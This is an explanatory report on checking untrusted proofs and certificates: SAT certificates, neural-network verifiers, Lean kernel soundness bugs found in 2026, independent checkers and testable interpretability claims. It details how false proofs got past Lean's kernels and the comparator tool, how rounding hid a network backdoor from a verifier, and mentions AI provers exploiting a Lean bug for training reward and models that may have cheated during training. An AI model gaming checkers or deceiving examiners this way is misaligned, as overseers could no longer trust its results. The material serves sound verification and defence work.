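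The checker is part of the trusted base, so a bug in it could let a false certificate through. Researchers have written an LRAT checker in the theorem prover ACL2 and proved it correct. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, AI agents build the verified checkers. The examiner doesn't have to trust those agents, provided that a trusted kernel confirms the proof and the examiner reads the theorem. The theorem should state that if the checker accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. It also has to cover the code that reads the formula from a file, because if that code misreads a clause, the certificate may be valid for a different formula. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) covers the alternative of converting the certificate into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

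Some certificates contain steps that nobody checks. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), the solver wrote "trusted additions" into its proofs whenever it added a clause to block part of the search. This can be a reasonable design, but the examiner needs a separate argument for every such clause, because a builder that could add them freely could prove anything.

### Guarantees about neural networks

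An examiner can check a counterexample from a neural-network verifier by running the classifier on the altered image. But testing can't confirm a guarantee that no small change to an image alters the classifier's answer, because the guarantee covers infinitely many images. Several verifiers have given false guarantees of this kind.

One cause is rounding. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so (1 + 10¹⁷) − 10¹⁷ comes out as 0, while 1 + (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) comes out as 1. A verifier that adds in one order can therefore reach a different result from a network that adds in another. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard systematically found images on which a verifier's guarantee was false. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding to put a backdoor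 into a network, and the verifier missed it completely. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected that others were possible. A deceptive builder could exploit rounding by writing either the verifier or the network.

Examiners can also plant counterexamples, as Xingjian Zhou and colleagues did in SoundnessBench. This benchmark contains networks trained to misclassify certain inputs that ordinary search methods fail to find. A verifier is wrong if it guarantees that the network classifies correctly throughout a region containing one of these inputs. The benchmark exposed bugs in established verifiers.

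A better solution is for the verifier to prove each guarantee. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac et al., 2022) added this to the verifier Marabou. A counterexample would have to satisfy a set of inequalities, and the proof is a list of multipliers that combine them into a contradiction. Suppose a counterexample would need x ≥ 3, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 2. Adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 3, which contradicts the third, so there is no counterexample. The checker only has to multiply and add, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

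ReLU neurons complicate this. When a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately and supply multipliers for each. Thirty such neurons could in the worst case require 2³⁰ lists of multipliers, or about a billion. Isac and colleagues found that proof production nearly always succeeded and added little to the running time, but they tested it on an aircraft collision-avoidance network that is tiny compared with a language model.

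Even a correct proof of this kind usually describes a network that calculates with exact numbers. The deployed network rounds, so the examiner still needs a bound on how much rounding can change its answers.

### Why "no bug found" is hard to certify

A bug report can include an input that triggers the bug, and running the program on that input confirms the bug. A report of "no bug found" has no such certificate. If it means that the program has no bugs, it is a claim about every possible input. A program that reads one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

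A proof can cover all inputs at once, but it may not be short. If every unsatisfiable formula had a certificate whose length grew at most polynomially with the formula's length, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most experts doubt. Even some obvious facts have long proofs in simple systems. In resolution, an early proof system for SAT solvers, a proof that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes, one per hole, must grow exponentially with n. DRAT and LRAT allow extra steps that make short proofs of this fact possible, but other facts probably have no short proof even in these systems.

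For a bug finder that works by trying inputs, "no bug found" means only that none of the inputs it tried caused a visible failure. The tool can list those inputs for the examiner to rerun, but this certifies nothing about the inputs it did not try. Similarly, an interpretability tool's report of no sign of deception in a language model does not certify that the model is free of deception. Nobody has stated precisely what a proof of that would have to rule out, and compact proofs about networks have so far dealt with much simpler claims.

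Random questions can sometimes replace a long certificate. Two graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, count as the same if renaming the points turns one into the other. A program that reports they are the same can supply the renaming. If it reports they differ, the examiner secretly picks one of the two, renames its points at random, and asks the program whether the result is the same as the first graph. If the two graphs were the same, the program could only guess which one the examiner had picked, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. A research-grant abstract on Grantome presents this as a way to check programs that compare graphs. The method depends on a symmetry that most searches for bugs don't have.

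### Errors in the certified statement

A valid certificate proves one precise statement, which may not be the one the examiner cares about. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such mismatches in five collections of mathematical problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Each problem has a version in ordinary language and one in Lean. Lean's kernel checks every proof of the Lean version, but it can't check whether that version matches the original problem.

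Automatic checks on 13 published variants of the collections, with 10,318 problems in all, produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings that a statement might go wrong, for example by dividing by something that could be zero. In 398 cases, the software proved a defect, such as a false theorem or a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Several variants contain the same problems, so these numbers aren't error rates. A single collection, ProverBench, contains 208 of the 398 proven defects. In that collection, the checks flagged 199 uses of axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

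Many of the warnings come from Lean's conventions. To avoid undefined values, Lean sets 2/0 to 0, and it sets 2 − 3 to 0 for natural numbers. A statement can therefore look right to a mathematician but mean something else in Lean.

Other defects are simple omissions. One problem is to prove that joining every pair of 997 points and marking the midpoints gives at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the theorem is false. Another problem is about a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms numbered by the divisors of n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version includes n = 0. In Lean, the list of divisors of zero is empty, so the sum is 0 and the assumption implies that 0 = 2⁰ = 1. Anything follows from a false assumption, so an AI could prove the Lean version without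 any number theory.

Defects in problem statements can make an AI prover look worse or better than it is. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven defects, one prover solved three of them and another solved two. Neither had solved any of the original versions. But when the researchers tested provers on a collection in which overly weak statements had been repaired, success rates fell. Nobody had noticed that a version of one of Paul Erdős's problems was weaker than he intended until an AI system found a trivial proof of it.

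Language models can help find these errors, but a person has to review their reports. On a test set with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of them, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. An examiner might accept that many false alarms for a few important theorems, but probably not for thousands.

A builder can also change what a statement means without changing how it looks. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes "+" between natural numbers mean multiplication. The second states the theorem 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean accepts the proof, and the usual tools for rechecking it and listing its axioms find nothing wrong. Lean also prints the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

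The kernel has made no mistake here, so a second kernel wouldn't help. Rute proposes that the examiner write the theorem independently, in a file the builder can't change, and that a program confirm the builder has proved exactly that theorem. Lean's comparator tool now does this check. The examiner still has to state the theorem correctly, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues' results show that this is difficult even for specialists.

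### Faults outside the proof

A correct proof of the right theorem still covers only part of a working program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of the main theorems they proved is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that didn't compress anything, but the agents proved other properties too.

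In the blog's test, a Claude agent received the code and standard bug-finding tools. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that the code didn't look verified. The agent ran the program about 105.8 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

The first bug was in the part that reads the structure of a ZIP archive, about which the agents had proved nothing. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could write far past the end of them, which is the kind of error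 that attackers exploit. The release notes of Lean (2026) list a fix on 14 April.

This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied, and it resembles the result for the CompCert compiler, whose faults were also outside its verified parts. But the 105.8 million runs mostly tested for crashes and memory errors, so they would not have revealed a wrong theorem about what the program should do.

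Faults in compiled code can also affect proofs. Lean's native_decide command runs a compiled calculation and accepts its result as proved. This is fast, but it adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. The security company Trail of Bits found such a fault in a function that extracts part of a text string. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that for a one-byte piece starting at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, while the compiled version returned the entire original string. Combining the two results proves that an empty string equals a non-empty one. The company used that contradiction to derive a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean marked as correct.

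The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem within about three hours of the report and the mismatch itself within five days. The kernel wasn't at fault, although Lean (2026) reports fixing a kernel bug in July that could also lead to false proofs.

AI provers have already benefited from faults like these. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three "proofs" from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that used the command "apply?". Because of a bug in older versions of Lean, their theorems never reached the kernel, yet Lean reported no error. The prover was rewarded during training for each proof that Lean accepted, so it could learn to use the bug without understanding it.

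An examiner can forbid native_decide and ask Lean to list the axioms behind each theorem. For the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the list includes an extra axiom that native_decide added. But Rute warns that the command that prints the list is ordinary user-interface code and may have bugs. He recommends exporting the finished proof and checking the proof and its axioms with a separate program, preferably on a different computer from the one that ran the builder's code.

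## Independent proof checkers and the soundness bugs of 2026

Rechecking a proof with a separate program helps only if that program doesn't make the same mistakes as the first one. In 2026, people and AI systems found several ways to get false proofs past Lean's kernel, and at least two of these proofs also passed a second kernel.

### How a small kernel works

Most of a proof assistant exists to help people find proofs. A person or an AI writes commands called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "use induction", which build a complete formal proof. The kernel then checks that proof. A faulty tactic can build a wrong proof, but a correct kernel will reject it. This design follows a principle named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that trust in a proof comes from the checker rather than the tactics.

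In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that it has the right type. For example, a proof of "if A and B are true, then B is true" is a function that takes a pair, made up of a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the second part. The kernel checks that the second part is a proof of B. Taking one part out of a larger value is called a projection, and several of the bugs below involve projections.

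A soundness bug in a kernel is a fault that lets someone prove False, a statement that should have no proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a builder that can prove False can prove any theorem.

A correct kernel can still accept an unsound proof if other code corrupts its memory. In a forum thread about the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct*, one reply points out that tactics have never been part of the trusted base, as long as they don't corrupt memory. But Rocq's users can corrupt its memory, so even a correct kernel is hard to trust when it runs in the same process as the builder's code.

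### Exported proofs and comparator

Lean has a similar weakness because a proof file can run programs while Lean reads it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a blog post by two people who work on formal methods, lists some of what a hostile file could do, such as changing what the word "theorem" means or altering the installed copy of Lean.

The solution is to export the finished proof and every definition it relies on to a text file that contains nothing that can run. An external checker, a kernel written separately from Lean's own, can then read the file without loading any of the builder's code. The best-known external checkers are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro and others are writing in Lean.

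The exported file isn't meant for people to read. In the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), James Hanson noted that the export of one basic fact about addition is 572 lines long, although its statement and proof take only a couple of lines in Lean. Another participant pointed out that the code that reads the file is also part of the trusted base.

Lean's comparator tool uses these files to check a proof from an untrusted builder:

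1. The examiner writes the theorem in a "challenge" file that the builder can't change.
2. Lean processes the builder's solution in a sandbox, which is meant to keep its code away from the rest of the computer.
3. The proof leaves the sandbox only as an exported text file.
4. Comparator confirms that the exported theorem is the one in the challenge file.
5. A kernel outside the sandbox checks the proof.

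This stops tricks that depend on running code next to the kernel. It doesn't help if the kernel in step 5 accepts a false proof from the text file, unless the examiner also runs a second kernel.

### De Moura's argument and the first results

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued in March 2026 that having several kernels makes it very difficult to get a false proof accepted, because the proof would have to pass every kernel.

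An early search by an AI seemed to support him. Claude Opus 4.6, guided by experts, found seven proofs of False in Rocq. In Lean, it found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, both external checkers, but none in the official kernel. So none of those three faults could have let a false proof past all of the Lean kernels.

But the search could reveal only what one model and its guides were able to find, and within months newer models had found faults in the official kernel too. Lean (2026) fixed one on 22 July, in version 4.32.1, and credited the discovery to Patrick Hulin with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject certain definitions that contained a free variable, a name that nothing introduces. This is roughly like accepting a proof that relies on an assumption h that nobody made. Exploiting the bug required hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Such code could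 already get a false proof accepted in cruder ways, and comparator blocked this exploit.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The official kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did a version of nanoda that was about a week out of date.

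The bug in the official kernel concerned nested types. A tree, for example, can be defined as a label together with a list of smaller trees, so the tree type appears inside the list type. To process this definition, the kernel makes a simplified copy of the list type with trees filled in, and then checks the copy. Some types take an argument that none of their parts use, called a phantom parameter. The copy left this argument out, so the kernel never checked it properly. A builder could put a badly typed expression there and use it to prove False.

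skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes de Moura's explanation of why nanoda also accepted the proof. Nanoda did check the argument, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection extracts part of a record and names the record's type, and nanoda didn't check that the named type was correct. Suppose one type of record holds a number and another holds a proof of False. No record of the second type can exist, but if a projection takes the number from a record of the first type and names the second type, nanoda accepts the number as a proof of False.

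Kumar's proof put a misnamed projection in a place the official kernel did not check. The old version of nanoda checked the projection but reported no error.

Finding one bug in each kernel isn't normally enough to get a false proof past both, because every step has to pass both. If one false step fools only the official kernel and another fools only nanoda, a file containing both steps will fail on both kernels. A missing check in one kernel makes this much easier, because the builder can use whatever the other kernel happens to accept in the unchecked part. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.2, this bug could be combined with unrelated faults in an external checker, and it worked even through comparator.

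Other common precautions would not have helped. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes using the fault to prove that 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0. The list of axioms, which exposes the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, was empty for this proof, and Lean's own rechecking program accepted it.

Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to the kernel on 28 July. De Moura's team pushed a fix within an hour of his report and released it the same day. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof had needed two separate bugs, but that people must keep both kernels up to date. The current version of nanoda rejected the proof, but its fix was only about a week old when Gopinathan reported the problem. Lean4lean had the same phantom-parameter bug as the official kernel because its code for such types was ported from that kernel. Before nanoda's fix, a proof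 like Kumar's would probably have passed the newest versions of all three kernels.

This one was deliberate. The blog post on soundness bugs describes it as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker he helped write. Human reviewers and Claude could easily see that the "disproof" was a cheat. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced together because models had recently become strong enough to find them.

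De Moura's comment on the bug report, according to Brossard, was "This is going to keep happening."

### The false proof that both kernels accepted in August

Soundness bugs kept appearing. The notes for version 4.33.0, which Lean (2026) released on 10 August, describe five soundness fixes and a sixth change that may also be a soundness fix. Two of the bugs affected people who relied on comparator with only the official kernel. One was the phantom-parameter bug, and the other came from a failure to recognise some propositions.

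Lean sorts types into numbered levels, with propositions at the bottom. A level can also be a formula, and some formulas put a type at the bottom only for certain values of their variables. The kernel failed to account for this in some of them. In a simpler bug, one of those that comparator did stop, a builder could give its own definitions the same names that the kernel generates internally when it processes nested types.

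Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August. Its notes (Lean, 2026) describe a false proof that passed both the official kernel and nanoda, apparently because both had the same mistake.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. Suppose two proofs show that some whole number is greater than 2, one using 3 as its example and the other using 5. Lean counts them as equal, so if a builder could project the example out of each proof, the results would also be equal, and 3 would equal 5. The kernel therefore has to forbid projections that take ordinary data out of a proof.

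To apply this rule, the kernel must first check whether a value is a proof. It did this by simplifying an expression as far as it could and testing whether the result was the marker for propositions. The simplification got stuck on some badly formed expressions. The kernel should have rejected them, but it treated them as non-propositions and skipped the rule. A builder could then extract the data and derive False. The official kernel also contained a second copy of the faulty test, which had to be fixed separately.

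Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have this bug. An examiner who ran only the official kernel and nanoda would have accepted the false proof, so this is the year's clearest common-mode failure between two kernels. It relied on one bug that both kernels shared, whereas the Collatz "disproof" needed a separate bug in each.

Nanoda did catch two false proofs based on another fault, in how the kernel reused earlier comparisons. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions mean the same thing. Its "yes" results are reliable, but it sometimes returns "no" for expressions that are equal. For example, it might match a with b and b with c, but fail to match a with c directly. To save time, the kernel had been grouping expressions it found to be equal. After it compared a with b and b with c, all three were in one group, so it would then return "yes" for a and c.

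The second answer is right, since a does equal c, but the change in answer is dangerous. When someone defines a type, Lean generates an induction rule for it and instructions for computing with that rule. A builder could arrange the comparisons so that the result was "no" while the kernel generated one part and "yes" while it generated the other. The rule could then require an induction hypothesis that the instructions omitted, and this mismatch was enough to prove False. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared. It also checks that each rule agrees with its instructions, which should catch such mismatches even if they have another cause.

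Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the comparison fault and reported it. An OpenAI agent then wrote the two false proofs. The same models also produced an exploit for the proposition bug. According to the blog post, it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all the bugs it reported or found some when a model cheated during training.

### Faults in the software under the kernel

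The same release also fixed two faults outside the kernel's logic. The first was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none remain. The 32-bit counter could overflow after a few billion references. The runtime could then free an object that was still in use, and other data could take its place. A builder could use this to prove False on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

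The second bug was in GMP, a library for calculating with very large whole numbers. Older versions of GMP gave wrong results in rare cases, and some official builds of Lean for Linux still used one. A kernel that relies on a wrong calculation can accept a false equation. Lean now requires a newer version of GMP, and by default its kernel rejects numbers that would take up more than 128 megabytes.

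A second kernel protects against such faults only if it uses different underlying software. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so the counter fault didn't affect it. A kernel written in Lean may be vulnerable even if its logic is correct. Two kernels written in different languages could still share a fault in GMP if both call it.

These cases partly support de Moura's argument. None of the false proofs described here is known to have passed current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean together. An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped all but one of those that got past comparator with the official kernel alone, and lean4lean probably would have stopped that one. But a builder can deliberately search for a bug in one kernel and try to exploit it with a proof that the others also accept. The recorded bugs are also only the ones that somebody found and reported.

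Max, a formal-methods researcher who wrote the blog post with Thomas, bet $256 that within a year an AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result will pass comparator and then mislead experts. For Max to win, at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss the proof, and nobody may find the flaw for at least 48 hours. A wrongly stated theorem would also count as a flaw. Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, bet against him, although he also expects more soundness bugs.

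Thomas argues that an exported proof can be inspected in many ways, and that a trick designed to fool the kernel usually fails some other test. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Examiners can automate this test and run it on every definition in a proof. Thomas is less confident that inspection would catch a small trick hidden in an enormous proof, and an AI can easily write a proof with millions of lines.

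### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that tests and compares Lean checkers. Breitner announced it in January 2026. By late February it had five checkers, three of them complete (the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean). The page for 28 November lists 36 entries in 14 programming languages, including COBOL, Fortran and TeX.

Each checker receives 97 invalid exported proofs that it should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 unusual ones with no agreed answer. The ranking puts soundness first, measured by how many invalid proofs a checker accepts. A checker may decline a test it can't handle, which doesn't count as a mistake. Of the 36 entries, 15 rejected all 97 invalid proofs, 12 accepted none but declined at least one, and nine accepted at least one.

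The most informative test for an examiner is "rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested". Judging by its name, it concerns the generated rules for nested types, the same difficult area as the Collatz bug. Six entries accept this invalid proof:

| Entry | Language | Invalid proofs accepted, of 97 | Invalid proofs declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoclo | Rust | 2 | 0 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 11 |
| lazylean | C++ | 3 | 0 |
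| metalean-slow | Lean | 4 | 19 |
| metalean-fast | Lean | 5 | 3 |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 0 |

The six entries use five languages, so using a different language didn't prevent the shared mistake. Some of the entries are probably related. The two metalean entries have the same version number, and the names of the two nanoclo entries suggest a common design. Even if each pair counts as one, four apparently separate checkers accept the same false proof. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts such clusters when one part of a problem is hard for everyone.

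The table contains other families. The entries kefir and kefir-wasm share a version number, as do pestka and pestka-wasm, and two entries are different releases of the official kernel. Four checkers with names starting with "con-" are written in Rust, assembly language and Lean, yet they decline the same six of the 141 introductory tests. Three more entries are called tenet, tenet-hs and tenet-jvm. Counting each family once reduces the 36 entries to 26, though names are only a hint about where the code came from.

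A checker with a different name may not be independent either. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page explains that lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". The checker rejects all 97 invalid proofs but also seven of the 150 valid ones. The arena's main table gives each checker's language and version but not who or what wrote it, so an examiner who wants to avoid checkers written by the builder's own model has to look into each one's history.

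Independence is also difficult because Lean has no complete written specification. When the Arena began, Breitner remarked that there was little to rely on except the official kernel's behaviour. Someone who learns the rules from that kernel may copy its mistakes. The official kernel also changes. In "eta-ctor", one of the 30 cases with no agreed answer, the stable release rejects the proof and a newer test version accepts it.

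A perfect score in the Arena is weaker evidence than it looks. The Arena offers its tests for download so that people can use them while writing a checker, and many of the tests reproduce known faults. Catching all 97 invalid proofs therefore doesn't put an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate, as it would if they were a secret random sample. One test, "proj-of-stuck-prop", appears to reproduce the August bug that fooled both kernels. No entry accepts it now, but that is little evidence that the entries would catch the next bug of this kind.

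Running several checkers doesn't take much computation. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's large mathematical library, by the Arena's estimate. Nanoda takes 16 minutes and the fastest entry, nano-lean, takes about one. An examiner could therefore pick several unrelated checkers after the builder delivers its proof, so that the builder can't design the proof around a known pair of kernels. Keeping the exported file is also worthwhile, because the examiner can check it again whenever someone fixes a kernel bug.

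### An AI-written verifier for Metamath

An examiner might also ask an AI to write the extra checker. Metamath is a good test of this because its rules are very simple. *AI-written Metamath verifier take II* (Goertzel, 2026) describes a failed first attempt in September 2025, when Zarathustra Goertzel asked Codex and Claude to write a verifier in the language Go. It passed the existing test suites, but Matthew House then inspected the code and found a long list of omissions.

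House concluded that writing a correct verifier requires an attention to detail that language models still lacked without close guidance or extremely thorough tests. Goertzel's own explanation is that the models were good at fixing errors that tests exposed but poor at following a specification. A verifier that omits a check still accepts every valid proof, so tests reveal the omission only if they include an invalid proof that the check should catch.

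Goertzel then had AI agents go through Metamath's specification and write a test for each claim in it. They wrote most of the roughly 70 new tests he added to the existing suite. With these tests, he found it relatively easy to fill the gaps in the verifier. However, agents that misread the specification could make the same mistake in a test and in the code.

For the second version, announced in May 2026, the agents completed mm-lean4, a verifier that Carneiro had begun in Lean, and proved that it follows Metamath's rules. They struggled with the proofs, and Goertzel mentions having to handle facts about the parser without adding "a bunch of cheap axioms". Carneiro pointed out some problems, which the agents fixed. The finished program checks set.mm, Metamath's main library, in about 42 seconds.

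Goertzel calls the result "plausibly correct". He looked over the main theorems and thought they were probably fine, but apologised in advance in case it turned out to be another dud. That caution seems reasonable, because a person still has to check that the theorems describe Metamath's rules correctly and cover the parser. The trusted base also includes Lean's kernel, and two months later Kumar published his Collatz "disproof". Anyone who relies on the new verifier should export its correctness proof and recheck it with a current kernel.

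## Interpretability claims as testable predictions

Claims about neural networks usually lack the exact form that lets a kernel reject a wrong proof. For example, "This attention head copies names" doesn't specify the model, the texts, or what would count as copying, so its author can reconcile it with almost any result. An examiner can test the claim only after someone turns it into predictions that could turn out false.

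### What a checkable claim contains

The published circuit for the IOI task includes heads called Name Movers. The table below states an example claim about one of them, precisely enough for a stranger to test whether it is true. The claim may well be false, because the head and thresholds are only illustrations. One test sentence is "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", where the right name is "Mary". A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities.

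| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | The public GPT-2 small file, identified by its checksum |
| Inputs | 1,000 IOI sentences that the examiner generates from a fixed template, with the right name first in half of them |
| Component | The output of head 9 in layer 9 at the last word |
| Score | The logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name |
| Ablation | Replacing the head's output with its output on a random sentence lowers the average score by at least 20% |
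| Interchange | Swapping in the head's output from a sentence with other names raises the logit of that sentence's answer by at least 1 in 80% of pairs |
| Control | Swapping outputs between sentences with the same answer changes the average score by less than 5% |
| Verdict | The claim fails if any of the three predictions fails |
| Code | One command that downloads the weights, runs the tests and prints the results on a fresh computer |

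The order of the names matters because a head that copied the first name would pass if the right answer always came first. Fixing the thresholds in advance stops a builder from measuring a 3% drop and then calling it substantial. The fresh computer matters because research code often depends on files or settings that exist only on its author's machine.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* (2025), a library for finding circuits, already records interventions this precisely, each as a list of four numbers. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8, at position 3 in the text, to 5.0. Anyone with the same model, feature dictionary and text can repeat the intervention.

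### Ablation and interchange interventions

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. For the claim in the table, it has three steps:

1. Run the model on the test sentences and record the average score, say 3.0.
2. Run it again, replacing the head's output with its output on a randomly chosen sentence.
3. Compare the averages. If the new one is 2.1, the score has dropped by 30%, and the prediction holds.

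A lower score after ablating the head would show that the head matters for the task, but not that it copies names. Ablating a head that passed the position of the right name to later layers would also lower the score.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two explanations, because it replaces the head's output with one from a particular sentence and predicts the result:

1. Run the model on "When Tom and Ann went out, Tom gave a drink to" and store the head's output.
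2. Run it on the sentence about Mary and John, using the stored output in place of the head's own.
3. Check which name's logit rises.

If the head copies names, the logit for "Ann" should rise, although that name isn't in the second sentence. If the head passes on a position, it now points to the second name, so the logit for "John" should rise. If the head does neither, the logits should hardly move.

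Strict IIT uses the same kind of swap to train networks. The underlying theory is causal abstraction, in which a simple description of a network is accurate if changing a variable in the description has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger (2025) describes many interpretability methods in these terms, including circuit analysis, SAEs and causal scrubbing. But someone still has to propose the description. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers may miss a network's structure if they test the wrong hypotheses.

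### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses these swaps to test an entire explanation. The method simultaneously makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is correct, then measures how much worse the network performs.

One of the post's examples is a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second, and part D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. A further part, C, supposedly doesn't matter. One round of the test might go as follows:

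1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".
2. D supposedly carries only the answer, so pick another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. On that input, A should be "yes" and B should be "no". Take A's value from any input whose first number is above 3, such as 6, and B's from any input whose second number isn't.
4. Replace everything that supposedly doesn't matter with values from random inputs. This includes C, as well as the second and third numbers that A receives.
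5. Run D on this mixture and record the error relative to the right answer in step 1.

After many rounds, the examiner compares the average error with that of the untouched network. Suppose A really detects only numbers above 7, and C handles those from 4 to 7. The untouched network still gets every answer right. But in this round A would miss the 6 and C would contain a random value, so the network would often answer "no", and the higher error would show that the hypothesis is false.

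Redwood Research also applied the method to a small network that checks whether brackets balance. One hypothesis was that two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The sequences "())(" and "(())" both pass the two heads' check, but only "(())" passes the third head's. If the hypothesis is right, swapping the two heads' outputs between these sequences should not change the network's answers, but swapping the third head's output should.

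A false explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. The method tests which inputs a component treats alike, so it can't distinguish a component that is active for numbers up to 3 from one that is active for numbers above 3. Redwood Research concedes that the test can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. Vague explanations also pass easily. "The network somehow works out the answer" allows swaps only between inputs with the same answer, so scrubbing hardly changes the network's output. An examiner should therefore consider how much an explanation rules out as well as how well it scores.

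### Statistical tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should perform as well as the full model. On a random example, each should be about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the network does on an example should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
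- Minimality: the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. The test adds random, presumably useless paths to the circuit, removes connections from them, and compares the effects with those of removing the circuit's own connections.

The tests covered two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained networks. The compiled circuits gave the expected results. Of the four found in trained networks, the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed independence and minimality, and the circuit for Python documentation passed only minimality. Both came from very small models. The IOI circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which chooses a year later than a given year, failed all three tests.

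Despite these failures, the IOI and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections did. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

Beating random circuits of the same size is much easier. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections. Every circuit beat all 100, so this test can't help an examiner choose between them.

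A circuit can also pass the equivalence test because there is too little data, since it passes unless the test detects a difference. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit's chance of outscoring the model to range from 40% to 60%. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 8 of 10 examples. A circuit with a true rate of 60% would do at least that well about 17% of the time, so the test can't reject the observed circuit. With 80 of 100, that probability is below one in ten thousand, and the circuit fails. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit, so an examiner should set the number of examples in advance and check that the test rejects circuits known to be wrong.

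### Choices that can make a false claim pass

Even with enough data, the result depends on what replaces a component's output. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every input. It carries no information about the input, but replacing the 10 with zero may disrupt everything downstream, and a builder could then wrongly claim that the component recognises names. Substituting the component's output from another sentence changes nothing, so the test correctly gives no support to that claim. Substituting its average output also works here, but when a component's output varies, using the average removes variation that later components may depend on.

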